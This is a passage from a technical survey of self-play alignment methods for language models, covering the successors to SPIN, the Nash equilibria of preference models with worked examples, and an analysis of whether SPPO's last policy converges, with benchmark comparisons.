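where ψ(r) is a penalty on the reward function. In SPIN, one network plays both parts, because the reward is λ log(π/π_t).

The penalty ψ determines which distance between π and p_data the policy minimises. If ψ only restricts rewards to the range from −R_max to R_max, the best reward function gives R_max to every response that is more probable under p_data than under π, and −R_max to every response that is less probable. The value of the game is then 2R_max times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Li and colleagues identify this case with SPIN under a linear loss.

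For the logistic loss that SPIN uses, they name the KL divergence instead. They base this on their convergence proof for λ of at least 1, but the loss within a single round is tied to a Jensen–Shannon divergence.

SPIN itself sets no R_max. Its ideal reward is log(p_data/π_t), which grows without limit as a response becomes rarer under the current model, and falls to minus infinity for a response that p_data never produces. Li and colleagues propose a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(E_{p_data}[r²] + E_π[r²]), with c > 0. Maximising separately for each response gives

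r(x,y) = (1/c) ( p_data(y|x) − π(y|x) ) / ( p_data(y|x) + π(y|x) )

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The policy then minimises a form of the χ² divergence, which compares p_data with an equal mixture of p_data and π. If a response is a thousand times more probable under p_data than under the model, SPIN's ideal reward is 6.9, while the bounded reward with c = 2 is just under 0.5 (own calculation).

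Their theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy under a linear loss. After K rounds, the gap is at most of order (D + B)R_max²/√K, where D and B describe how far the starting policy and reward could be from their targets. Halving the reward range R_max therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, but part of that improvement is only a change of units, because the gap is measured in reward. Dividing by R_max gives a bound on the total variation distance with one factor of R_max instead of two (own calculation). SPIN has no finite R_max, so the guarantee does not cover it. This does not show that SPIN fails, because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

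Li and colleagues also question the labels. SPIN always counts the demonstration as the winner, although for some prompts it is no better than the model's own answer, or is partly worse. This is not an error if the goal is to match p_data, which includes bad answers, but when the goal is a better model, the reward function learns to favour whatever distinguishes the demonstration, including its faults. A bounded reward limits the influence of any one such pair but does not correct the label.

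### What the successors changed

The classifier in SPACE estimates the probability that a response y is a demonstration. With equal numbers of demonstrations and generated responses, that probability is p_data(y)/(p_data(y) + π_t(y)). The model expresses this probability as σ(s(y)), where s(y) = log(π(y)/π_t(y)), and training minimises

−log σ(s(y)) − log σ(−s(y'))

for each demonstration y and generated response y'. SPIN's loss can fall while both responses become less probable. Here, a drop in the demonstration's probability raises the first term, and Wang and colleagues observed that the reward for demonstrations rose during SPACE training. In the ideal case a single round reaches p_data, so further rounds are useful only because real training is inexact.

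SPACE raised Mistral-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 50.18 in the first round and 52.43 in the fifth. The comparison with SPIN is somewhat unfair because Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for models that have already had supervised fine-tuning. Generating three responses per prompt instead of one added about a point in the first round but nothing by the third, and took almost three times as much computing time.

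T-SPIN drops SPIN's reference policy and adds a comparison with the initial model's responses to guard against a vanishing training signal. Wang and colleagues dropped the reference policy because, with SPIN, nearly half of the training samples combined a higher reward with a lower log-likelihood. Their experiments help to separate the effects of the two changes. After five rounds from the Zephyr checkpoint, SPIN scored 40.62, T-SPIN without the added comparison 41.79, and full T-SPIN 43.47, so both changes seem to help. The scores are weaker evidence that the signal vanishes in SPIN, because the added comparison changes the loss from the second round onwards whether or not the signal has vanished.

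Li and colleagues turned their quadratic penalty into an algorithm called self-play imitation fine-tuning (SPIF). SPIF fits β log(π/π_t) by least squares to a target of 1/c for demonstrations and −1/c for generated responses, and adds a penalty on the squared log-ratio with weight ζ. They ran it for three rounds on each of three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples. In the first round on Qwen3-4B, SPIF's rewards were much smaller than SPIN's, and its gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100, without the collapse they saw in SPIN.

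The bound on the reward is too loose to keep the policy in check, though (own calculation). Li and colleagues used β = 0.001 and c = 2, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 500, which in principle lets a response's probability grow by a factor of e^500. The added penalty, with ζ = 0.001, reduces the target log-ratio to between 0.5 and 1, depending on how one averages over the two datasets. Near p_data, exact updates with the penalty would shrink the gap in log-odds by a quarter to a half in each round, while updates without it would overshoot by a factor of about 250. Yet when Li and colleagues removed the penalty, scores on four benchmarks fell by only 0.04 to 1.87 points, so training evidently stops long before the exact minimum, as it probably does with SPIN.

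The averages below compare the methods after their last round. We calculated those in the SPIF rows from the four benchmark scores that Li and colleagues report, which come from five random seeds.

| Experiment | Starting model | Supervised | SPIN | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B, ten benchmarks | 38.56 | 42.01 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B, ten benchmarks | 48.42 | not tabulated | 48.57 | 52.43 |
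| SPIF, Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 66.67 |
| SPIF, Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 65.53 |
| SPIF, Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 74.02 |

The supervised model in the first row used all 200,000 demonstrations, four times as many as the self-play methods. In the SPIF experiments, the average scores for SPIN and supervised training are within 0.2 points of each other on all three models. On GSM8K, which these averages leave out, SPIN led by 2.2 points on Mistral-7B and 0.6 on Qwen3-4B. These differences are all smaller than the gap of nearly six points between SPIN and further supervised training in the original experiment.

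The successors beat supervised training by 0.7 to 1.8 points in the rows that allow a comparison. Each result comes from the group that proposed the method, and SPACE is the only one of the three that a competing group has also tested here. Li and colleagues found that SPACE beat SPIN on average on all three models. After three rounds, however, its lead was 0.3 to 0.9 points (own calculation), compared with 2.5 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

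SPIF improved Qwen3-4B by 3.4 points and Qwen3-14B by only 1.1. The larger model may have had less room to improve on these benchmarks, or less to learn from dialogues that an OpenAI model wrote in 2023. When Li and colleagues extended the Qwen3-4B run to six rounds, the benchmark average levelled off after the third. They attribute this to the limits of imitation, but again the evidence is a flat benchmark curve rather than a measured distance from p_data.

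## What is the Nash equilibrium of a preference model?

The Nash equilibrium of a preference model is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, according to that model. If one response beats every other response to a prompt, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, as would a policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward. If no response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy mixes several responses. SPPO and the Nash methods target this policy or a penalised version of it.

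### The preference game

In the game that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) describe in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, each of two players chooses a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the probability that the first response beats the second:

P(π ≻ π') = E_{y∼π, y'∼π'}[ P(y ≻ y') ]

The formulas in this section omit the prompt because a policy can treat each prompt separately, so the game splits into one game per prompt. The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), which makes the game constant-sum, meaning that any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. This assumes that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to one, which also means that a response has a win rate of one half against itself.

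The target is the policy with the best guaranteed win rate:

π* = argmax_π min_π' P(π ≻ π')

When both players choose π*, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues also call this policy the "von Neumann winner".

Such a policy always exists. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. If v is the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, the theorem implies that the second player can hold the first to v, and so can guarantee 1 − v. Both players have the same options and rules, so their guarantees are equal, which means v = 1 − v and v is one half. A policy that achieves this guarantee wins at least half the time against every opponent, and when both players use it, each wins exactly half.

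The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this guarantee. In the form that Wu and colleagues use for SPPO, it is

Gap(π) = max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − min_π' P(π ≻ π')

The first term is the win rate of the best opponent, and the second is the win rate of π against that opponent. The two add up to one, so the gap equals 2 max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − 1. It is zero at an equilibrium and one if some opponent always wins. The best opponent can be a policy that gives a single response, because a mixture's win rate is the average of the win rates of its responses. With three responses, three comparisons are enough. A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, so testing a limited set of opponents gives only a lower bound on the gap.

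### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.7. Each row below gives one response's win rates.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. To check this, one computes the win rate of each response against the mixture (own calculation):

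A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.3 = 0.5

B: 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/9 × 0.5 + 4/9 × 0.8 = 0.5

C: 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/9 × 0.2 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 0.5

Against the equilibrium policy, no response wins more than half the time, so no mixture of responses does either, and the duality gap is zero. Against any other policy, at least one of the three responses wins more than half the time. In a cycle of three, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin above one half in the match between the other two. The margins are 0.3 for B against C, 0.2 for C against A, and 0.4 for A against B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 4. C has the highest probability even though its one victory is the narrowest, because only C beats A. A gains 0.4 against B and loses 0.2 against C, so C must be twice as likely as B to hold A's win rate to one half.

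The other obvious policies all have a positive gap (own calculation):

| Policy | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Always B | A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Always C | B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One third each | A | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Equilibrium | none better than even | 0.50 | 0 |

For a short list of responses, linear programming finds the equilibrium directly. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses this to choose among samples without training the model. Its method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from the reference policy, compares them in pairs with a preference model, and returns the equilibrium distribution over them. A language model could write far too many responses for a linear program to handle, so the training methods in the next sections approach the equilibrium through repeated updates.

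Bradley–Terry scores put responses in a single order, so they cannot represent this cycle. Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data, but the fitted scores depend on which responses they compare, whereas the true pairwise probabilities do not. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If the three responses are equally common in the data, the model gives A the highest score and predicts that it beats each of the others 60% of the time (own calculation). A policy that maximises this reward always answers A and loses to C 70% of the time. If 80% of the sampled responses are A, 10% are B and 10% are C, then C gets the highest score. If the responses are sampled from the equilibrium, all three scores are equal.

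Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three responses C, A, B from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Consistent rankings limit how strong such a cycle can be. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons, so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. In the earlier example, they add up to 2.4 (own calculation). A preference model with those numbers cannot be the average of people with consistent rankings, so either some people's own preferences form cycles or the model has introduced part of the cycle.

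### When one response beats every other

In social choice theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons. When a prompt has a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Against a policy that sometimes gives other responses, an opponent that always gives the Condorcet winner ties when the policy does the same and wins more than half the time otherwise. The opponent's overall win rate is above one half, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

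Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner: it beats every other response with probability above one half, however small its lead in score. Solving for the Nash equilibrium therefore gives the same policy as maximising the reward.

Policies can beat one another in a cycle even when there is a Condorcet winner among responses. In an example that Munos and colleagues adapt from non-transitive dice, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy picks uniformly from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. But the equilibrium over all nine responses is to answer 9 every time. Finding three trained models that beat one another in a cycle would therefore not show that the underlying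 preferences are cyclic.

The Nash equilibrium and the policy with the highest average reward can also differ under Bradley–Terry if the policy is restricted to certain distributions. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 give the highest average reward, 0.73. The third response alone averages 0.69, yet it beats that mixture with probability 50/99, slightly more than half. The second response's large lead counts in full toward the average reward, but its effect on the win rate is limited because a win rate can't exceed one.

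A penalty towards the reference policy μ has a similar effect. In the regularised game, each player's payoff also falls by τ times the KL divergence of their policy from μ. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. By the closed-form solution from the first section, it satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ )

so a win rate takes the place that the reward has in penalised reward maximisation. The two are on different scales. A lead of 2.2 in score corresponds to a win probability of 0.9, and doubling that lead raises the probability only to 0.99. The regularised equilibrium therefore generally differs from the penalised reward maximiser, even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Koriyama and Liang (2026) show in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that the two coincide if the payoff is a difference of scores. That is the case under Bradley–Terry when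 the payoff is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), instead of the win probability.

### A population of three groups

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can reflect diverse preferences better than a reward does. Their example has three groups of nearly equal size. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs. Across the population, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each with a probability of about 2/3.

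Let the first group's share be 1/3 − ε and the other two shares 1/3 + ε/2 each. If ε is slightly positive, response 1 gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, so the policy that maximises reward always gives response 1. If ε is slightly negative, that policy always gives response 2. The equilibrium probabilities of the three responses are 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε. When the first group shrinks from 34.3% to 32.3%, the reward-maximising policy switches from always giving response 2 to always giving response 1, while no equilibrium probability moves by more than two percentage points.

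This contrast arises partly because the reward maximiser has no KL penalty. The scores barely change when ε changes sign, so a policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty would also move only slightly. The equilibrium changes smoothly in this example because the preferences form a cycle. With only two responses, it jumps from always giving the first to always giving the second when the majority shifts from 51% for the first to 51% for the second.

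The equilibrium also does not match each response's probability to the size of the group that likes it best (own calculation). Suppose the first group makes up 20% of the population and the others 40% each. The equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of 0.4 each and response 3 a probability of 0.2. The third group is twice as large as the first, yet its favourite, response 3, is half as likely as the first group's favourite, response 2. Shrinking the first group narrows response 2's win over response 1, so it takes less of response 3 to balance the other two.

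### What the equilibrium does not guarantee

An equilibrium guarantees a win rate, which is a purely relative measure. If every response a model can write to a medical question contains a dangerous error, the game still has an equilibrium, made up of one or more of those responses. When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is the same whether that response beats its rivals 51% or 99% of the time. Errors in the preference model also carry over to the equilibrium.

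The equilibrium can satisfy the guarantee without beating other policies. In the A-B-C example, it wins exactly half the time against every policy, including the one that always gives B. A policy that always gives A would beat that opponent 90% of the time. A benchmark that measures win rates against one fixed opponent can therefore rank an exploitable policy above the equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang raise a related objection to using the equilibrium as the target. It is optimized against the worst possible opponent, and they doubt that such pessimism is always appropriate for fine-tuning a generative model.

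The equilibrium also depends on which responses are available. Without B, the equilibrium would give C all the probability, because C beats A. Adding B reduces C's probability to 4/9, because B beats C 80% of the time. B gets only 2/9, and A gets 1/3 because it beats B.

### Which responses and which shares

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), makes the question of fairness to different views more precise. It considers games with payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ. The game described above is the case Ψ(t) = t. The results assume that no two different responses are tied.

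When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural generalisation is the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. In the A-B-C example, it contains all three. A game is Smith consistent if every equilibrium policy gives probability only to responses in this set. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a function Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency holds if and only if

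Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

The first condition makes the game symmetric between the players, and the second makes losing a comparison worse than tying it. Plain win rates and log-odds satisfy both conditions. Shi and colleagues credit the win-rate case to an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues. Some preference models used in practice do not meet the first condition, because the probabilities they give for the two presentation orders of a pair need not add up to one.

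The reason is easiest to see with plain win rates. Suppose a policy gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set and some to responses inside it. An opponent can copy the policy but drop the outside responses and scale up the remaining probabilities. This opponent wins half the time against the inside responses and more than half the time against the outside ones, so it beats the original policy. If the policy gives all its probability to outside responses, any response in the Smith set beats it.

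Smith consistency determines which responses can appear but says little about their shares. These three payoffs are all Smith consistent, and they lead to different equilibria in the A-B-C example (own calculation):

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Log-odds | 0.313 | 0.191 | 0.496 |
| Majority result only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The last payoff depends only on which response wins more than half the time. It is not continuous at 1/2, so the general theorem does not cover it, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent. Smith consistency can also exclude responses that lose only narrowly. A fourth response D that lost to each of the other three by 49% to 51% would get no probability, while B, which loses to A nine times out of ten, would keep its share.

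Preference matching is a stricter standard, under which the policy must reproduce the population's preferences in its own probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, the matching policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), so if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy gives that response 51% of the time. The equilibrium of the plain preference game gives it every time. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three conditions can fix this by making every target policy with positive probabilities the unique equilibrium of its game. First, every response has the same constant payoff against itself. Second, the payoff of one response against another is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, since a pairwise preference under Bradley–Terry depends only on that ratio. Third, neither the constant nor the function depends on the target or on the number of possible responses.

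Shi and colleagues do give a payoff that achieves preference matching, but it depends on the number of possible responses, which is unknown and enormous for a language model. Their theorem also covers only games without a penalty. Suppose the payoff is the log-odds, the penalty has a weight of 1, and the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. Under Bradley–Terry, the regularised equilibrium is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the matching policy (own calculation). A real reference policy is far from uniform, so in practice it would skew the equilibrium towards the responses it makes more likely.

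### A Markov chain as a different target

Koriyama and Liang propose to replace the equilibrium with the long-run distribution of a process that keeps revising its response. They call the method Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF). Given a current response y, it draws the next response y' with probability

K(y'|y) ∝ μ(y') exp( U(y, y') )

where U(y, y') is larger the more people prefer y' to y. The procedure starts with a response from the reference policy μ and repeats the step. A Markov chain is a process of this kind, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Koriyama and Liang prove that, for bounded U, the distribution of responses converges to a single stationary distribution, which a further step leaves unchanged. This distribution is the method's target.

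The speed depends on how far U is from a sum of two terms, one for each response. If s is the largest error that remains after the best such fit, each step multiplies the total variation distance to the target by at most

min( 1 − e^(−2s), s )

which is always less than one. With log-odds under Bradley–Terry, s is zero, and the chain reaches the penalised reward maximiser in one step. For small s, Koriyama and Liang show that the Markov target and the regularised equilibrium differ by an amount that shrinks faster than s itself. In a simulation with 20 artificial responses, the two nearly coincided.

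They separate when preferences carry more weight relative to the reference. For the A-B-C example with a uniform reference and U(y, y') = (P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2)/τ, the two targets give A, B and C these probabilities (own calculation):

| Penalty weight τ | Regularised equilibrium | Markov target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355, 0.319, 0.326 | 0.354, 0.320, 0.326 |
| 0.1 | 0.392, 0.225, 0.383 | 0.355, 0.317, 0.328 |
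| Approaching 0 | 0.333, 0.222, 0.444 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

As τ approaches zero, the chain almost always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so it spends equal time at each.

The main practical attraction is that a user can ask for another response based on the current one. In Koriyama and Liang's example, three annotators have rankings that form a symmetric cycle, and one of them keeps sampling until their favourite response appears. This takes three attempts on average if each response is drawn independently from the equilibrium, but two if each new response is the one that most people prefer to the current one. The difference comes from using the current response, since the stationary distribution in this example is uniform, like the equilibrium.

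The drawback is that the Markov target can give a Condorcet winner little probability. Suppose response D now beats A, B and C, each with probability 0.51. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, D has a probability of 27% in the regularised equilibrium but only 8% in the Markov target (own calculation). As τ approaches zero, D's probability rises to 100% in the equilibrium and falls to zero in the Markov target. This happens because the chain moves towards whichever response most strongly beats the current one, and A, B and C beat one another by much larger margins than D beats any of them.

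## Does self-play preference optimization reach the equilibrium?

In theory, the average of SPPO's policies approaches the Nash equilibrium, but the final policy may not. The final policy converges when one response beats all the others and the update steps are small enough. If the equilibrium gives every possible response some probability, exact updates move the policy away from it. The published models did not reach the equilibrium, since the last SPPO model lost to a model trained with a rival method when judged by the preference model that supplied SPPO's labels.

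### From win rates to a regression

SPPO starts from the update in the first section, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) and rescales. Taking logarithms gives

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

where Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t. The right-hand side says by how much the log-probability of each response should change. Wu and colleagues train the model to match it by least squares, minimising

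E_{y∼π_t}[ ( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η P(y ≻ π_t) + log Z_t )² ]

If the policy class contains the ideal update, this loss is zero there.

Neither the win rate nor Z_t is known exactly. SPPO estimates the win rate by sampling K responses to each prompt and comparing every pair with the preference model. A response's estimated win rate P̂ is its average win probability against all K responses, including a tie with itself. Estimating Z_t would take more samples and comparisons, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with the constant η/2. The target for each log-ratio is then η(P̂ − 1/2), so a response's probability should stay the same if it wins half its comparisons, rise if it wins more, and fall if it wins fewer.

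DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO) both constrain only the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's, and IPO fits that gap to a fixed number. SPPO gives each response's log-ratio its own target. If the preference model is certain about a pair and the win-rate estimate uses no other comparisons, the winner's target is η/2 and the loser's is −η/2. Wu and colleagues regard these separate targets as SPPO's main advantage over DPO and IPO.

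The constant η/2 is the lowest value that log Z_t can take. A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, and by Jensen's inequality the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z_t ≥ η/2. The two are equal only when every response has the same win rate. Otherwise the target probabilities add up to more than one, and no policy can meet them all (own calculation). The gap between log Z_t and η/2 is at most η²/8, which is small for small η. Wu and colleagues also calculate log Z_t for a large number of responses in a strict order, where the better one always wins. They get about 0.54η at η = 1 but nearly η at η = 1,000, the value they used in training. They kept η/2 because it fits the opposite case, where each comparison is a coin flip.

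Winata and colleagues describe SPPO as Nash learning with no weight on a fixed reference policy. The SPPO loss in their paper squares only the win-rate term. This must be a misprint, because minimising the loss as printed would make every sampled response less likely.

### One player instead of two

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) independently derived the same update in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and also called their method Self-Play Preference Optimization, abbreviated SPO. Earlier methods for such games trained two policies against each other, which is unstable and requires memory for both. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough, because two copies that start out identical and use the same learning rule get identical updates from the symmetric game and stay identical.

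The regret bound from the first section then applies, so the average policy after T rounds is within 2 × regret/T of the equilibrium. For single responses to a prompt, the learning rule can be Hedge, the multiplicative update that SPPO uses. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks and left language models to future work. Wu and colleagues contributed the regression loss, which makes the update practical for a large language model.

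### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 in the SPPO paper assumes that the policy class contains every update and that η is of order 1/√T. Under these conditions, the average of the policies from T rounds has a duality gap of order 1/√T. Wu and colleagues derive this from a 1999 theorem by Freund and Schapire, but a direct proof is short (own calculation). Adding up the logarithmic update over all rounds gives

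log π_{T+1}(y) = log π_1(y) + η Σ_t P(y ≻ π_t) − Σ_t log Z_t

The left-hand side is at most zero because no probability exceeds one. Each log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8, and the sum of the win rates is T times the win rate of y against the average policy, π̄. Rearranging gives

P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8

If no response beats π̄ with probability much greater than half, π̄ is close to equilibrium. A small η makes the second term shrink slowly, while a large η leaves a permanent error in the third. With the best η, the duality gap is at most √(2L/T), where L is the largest value of log(1/π_1(y)) over all responses.

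For a language model, L is large. A 300-token response with a probability of 0.6 per token has a value of 153. If no response had a higher value, the bound would fall below one, the largest possible gap, only after 306 rounds, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take about 30,000 (own calculation). Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds. At η = 1,000, the third term alone is 125, so the bound stays above the largest possible gap however many rounds they run, though the true gap may be far smaller.

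The theorem also does not describe the model people would deploy. Wu and colleagues evaluated the policy from each round, but never the mixture of those policies. Swamy and colleagues point out that a single policy can represent the mixture if the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The distributions that a neural network can express generally do not form a convex class. Swamy and colleagues' practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data.

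### Why the last policy can move away

Suppose the equilibrium policy π* gives every response a positive probability. No response beats π* more than half the time, and the win rates of the responses, weighted by their probabilities under π*, average exactly one half. So each response must win exactly half the time against π*, which means that P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2 for every policy π_t. Substituting the update into the KL divergence then gives

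KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2 ≥ 0

The last step uses Jensen's inequality as before. An exact update therefore never reduces the divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy. It leaves the divergence unchanged only if every response does equally well against π_t, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium. The increase in each round is exactly log Z_t − η/2.

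In the A-B-C example of the previous section, the equilibrium is (0.333, 0.222, 0.444). If the policy starts at one third each, A has a win rate of 0.567 against it, and B and C each have 0.467. With η = 1, the update changes the policy to (0.356, 0.322, 0.322), and its divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.0378 to 0.0389 (own calculation). The update lowers C's probability because C loses more often than it wins against the current policy, even though C's probability is higher at the equilibrium.

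With such small steps the drift is slow. Near the equilibrium, the policy takes nearly 40 rounds to circle it once at η = 1 and ends each circuit about two thirds further away. At η = 10, the swings are much faster (own calculation):

| Policy | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.13 |
| After round 2 | 0.690 | 0.031 | 0.279 | 0.26 |
| After round 4 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.937 | 0.52 |
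| After round 7 | 0.002 | 0.961 | 0.038 | 0.75 |
| After round 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.39 |
| Average of all eleven policies | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.10 |

The average policy is slightly better than the starting policy, but the policy after round 10 is three times as far from equilibrium as the starting policy. If a developer released the last checkpoint, the model would almost always give the same answer, which would be A, B or C depending on when training stopped.

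Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove the general result for two players in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*. When an equilibrium gives every option some probability, play moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. This happens even if the step size decreases over time, and it also happens with a wider family of learning rules, including versions of gradient descent.

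Swamy and colleagues saw this circling in a simulated four-legged robot. Their preference function compares the robot's final positions in two attempts. Each position loses to those in the slice of the plane just ahead of it, so the preferences form a cycle around the centre. Within a slice, the position further from the centre wins. By symmetry, the equilibrium is spread evenly over all directions. During training, however, the robot's final position moved in full circles around the centre, so it matched the equilibrium only when averaged over the run.

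Two changes to the update, neither of which SPPO makes, can make the last policy converge. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes one, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Zhang, Fazel and Du, 2025) gives a last-iterate guarantee for the other, optimistic multiplicative weights.

### When one response beats every other

The last policy does converge if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and a single response w has the highest score. Against any opponent, w then has a higher win rate than every other response y. Each update changes their log-odds by

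η ( P(w ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_t) )

which is always positive and does not shrink to zero, so the probability of w approaches one for any η (own calculation).

How long this takes depends on how often the better response wins. Suppose there are only two responses and the better one wins 90% of the time. Its log-odds rise by 0.4η per round, so with η = 1 its probability goes from 0.1 to above 0.99 in 17 rounds. If it wins only 51% of the time, the same change takes 680 rounds.

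Without Bradley–Terry, a response can beat every rival and still do worse than one of them against the current policy. Suppose D beats A, B and C 51% of the time each. From a start of one quarter each, D has a win rate of 0.508 and A has 0.548, because A does so well against B. A therefore gains more than D in the first round. For small enough η, D still wins in the end. Let w beat each rival with probability at least 1/2 + δ, and let q be the current probability of all responses other than w. Then w's own win rate exceeds one half by at least δq, while log Z_t exceeds η/2 by at most 5η²q/16. The log-probability of w therefore rises by at least

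ηq ( δ − 5η/16 )

per round (own calculation). When η is below 3.2δ, this is positive until q reaches zero, so the last policy converges to always giving w. For D, δ is 0.01, which guarantees convergence for η below 0.032. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

Bailey and Piliouras cover the case where the equilibrium leaves some options out. Play then converges to the smallest face that contains all the equilibria, which is the set of policies that use only options found in some equilibrium. If one response beats every other, play converges to that response. If there are three good responses in a cycle and one bad one, the probability of the bad response goes to zero, but the policy continues to move away from the equilibrium among the other three.

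Swamy and colleagues also show that the average policy converges faster when there is a clear winner among the options. If that option beats every rival by more than the rivals beat one another, the distance from equilibrium falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. But their bound grows with the number of options, so it is of little use for complete responses from a language model.

### The original experiments

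The 2024 SPPO experiments used two small instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, a third in each of three rounds. The policy sampled five responses per prompt, PairRM compared them, and training used only the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. PairRM does not assign each response a single score, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

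The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for the judge's bias toward longer answers. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran DPO and IPO in the same loop.

| Model | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, IPO | Mistral, SPPO | Llama, SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.11 | 17.11 | 17.11 | 22.92 |
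| Round 1 | 23.81 | 23.78 | 24.79 | 31.73 |
| Round 2 | 24.23 | 21.08 | 26.89 | 35.15 |
| Round 3 | 22.30 | 20.06 | 28.53 | 38.77 |

SPPO was the only method that kept improving after the second round, and most of its advantage over the others appeared in the later rounds. Its lead over DPO depends on the DPO implementation. Snorkel, a publicly released Mistral model trained with three rounds of DPO and PairRM, scored 26.39, which reduces SPPO's lead from 6.2 points to 2.1. Snorkel's answers were also much longer, averaging 2,736 characters compared with 2,163 for SPPO, and its raw win rate was nearly as high, at 30.22 compared with 31.02.

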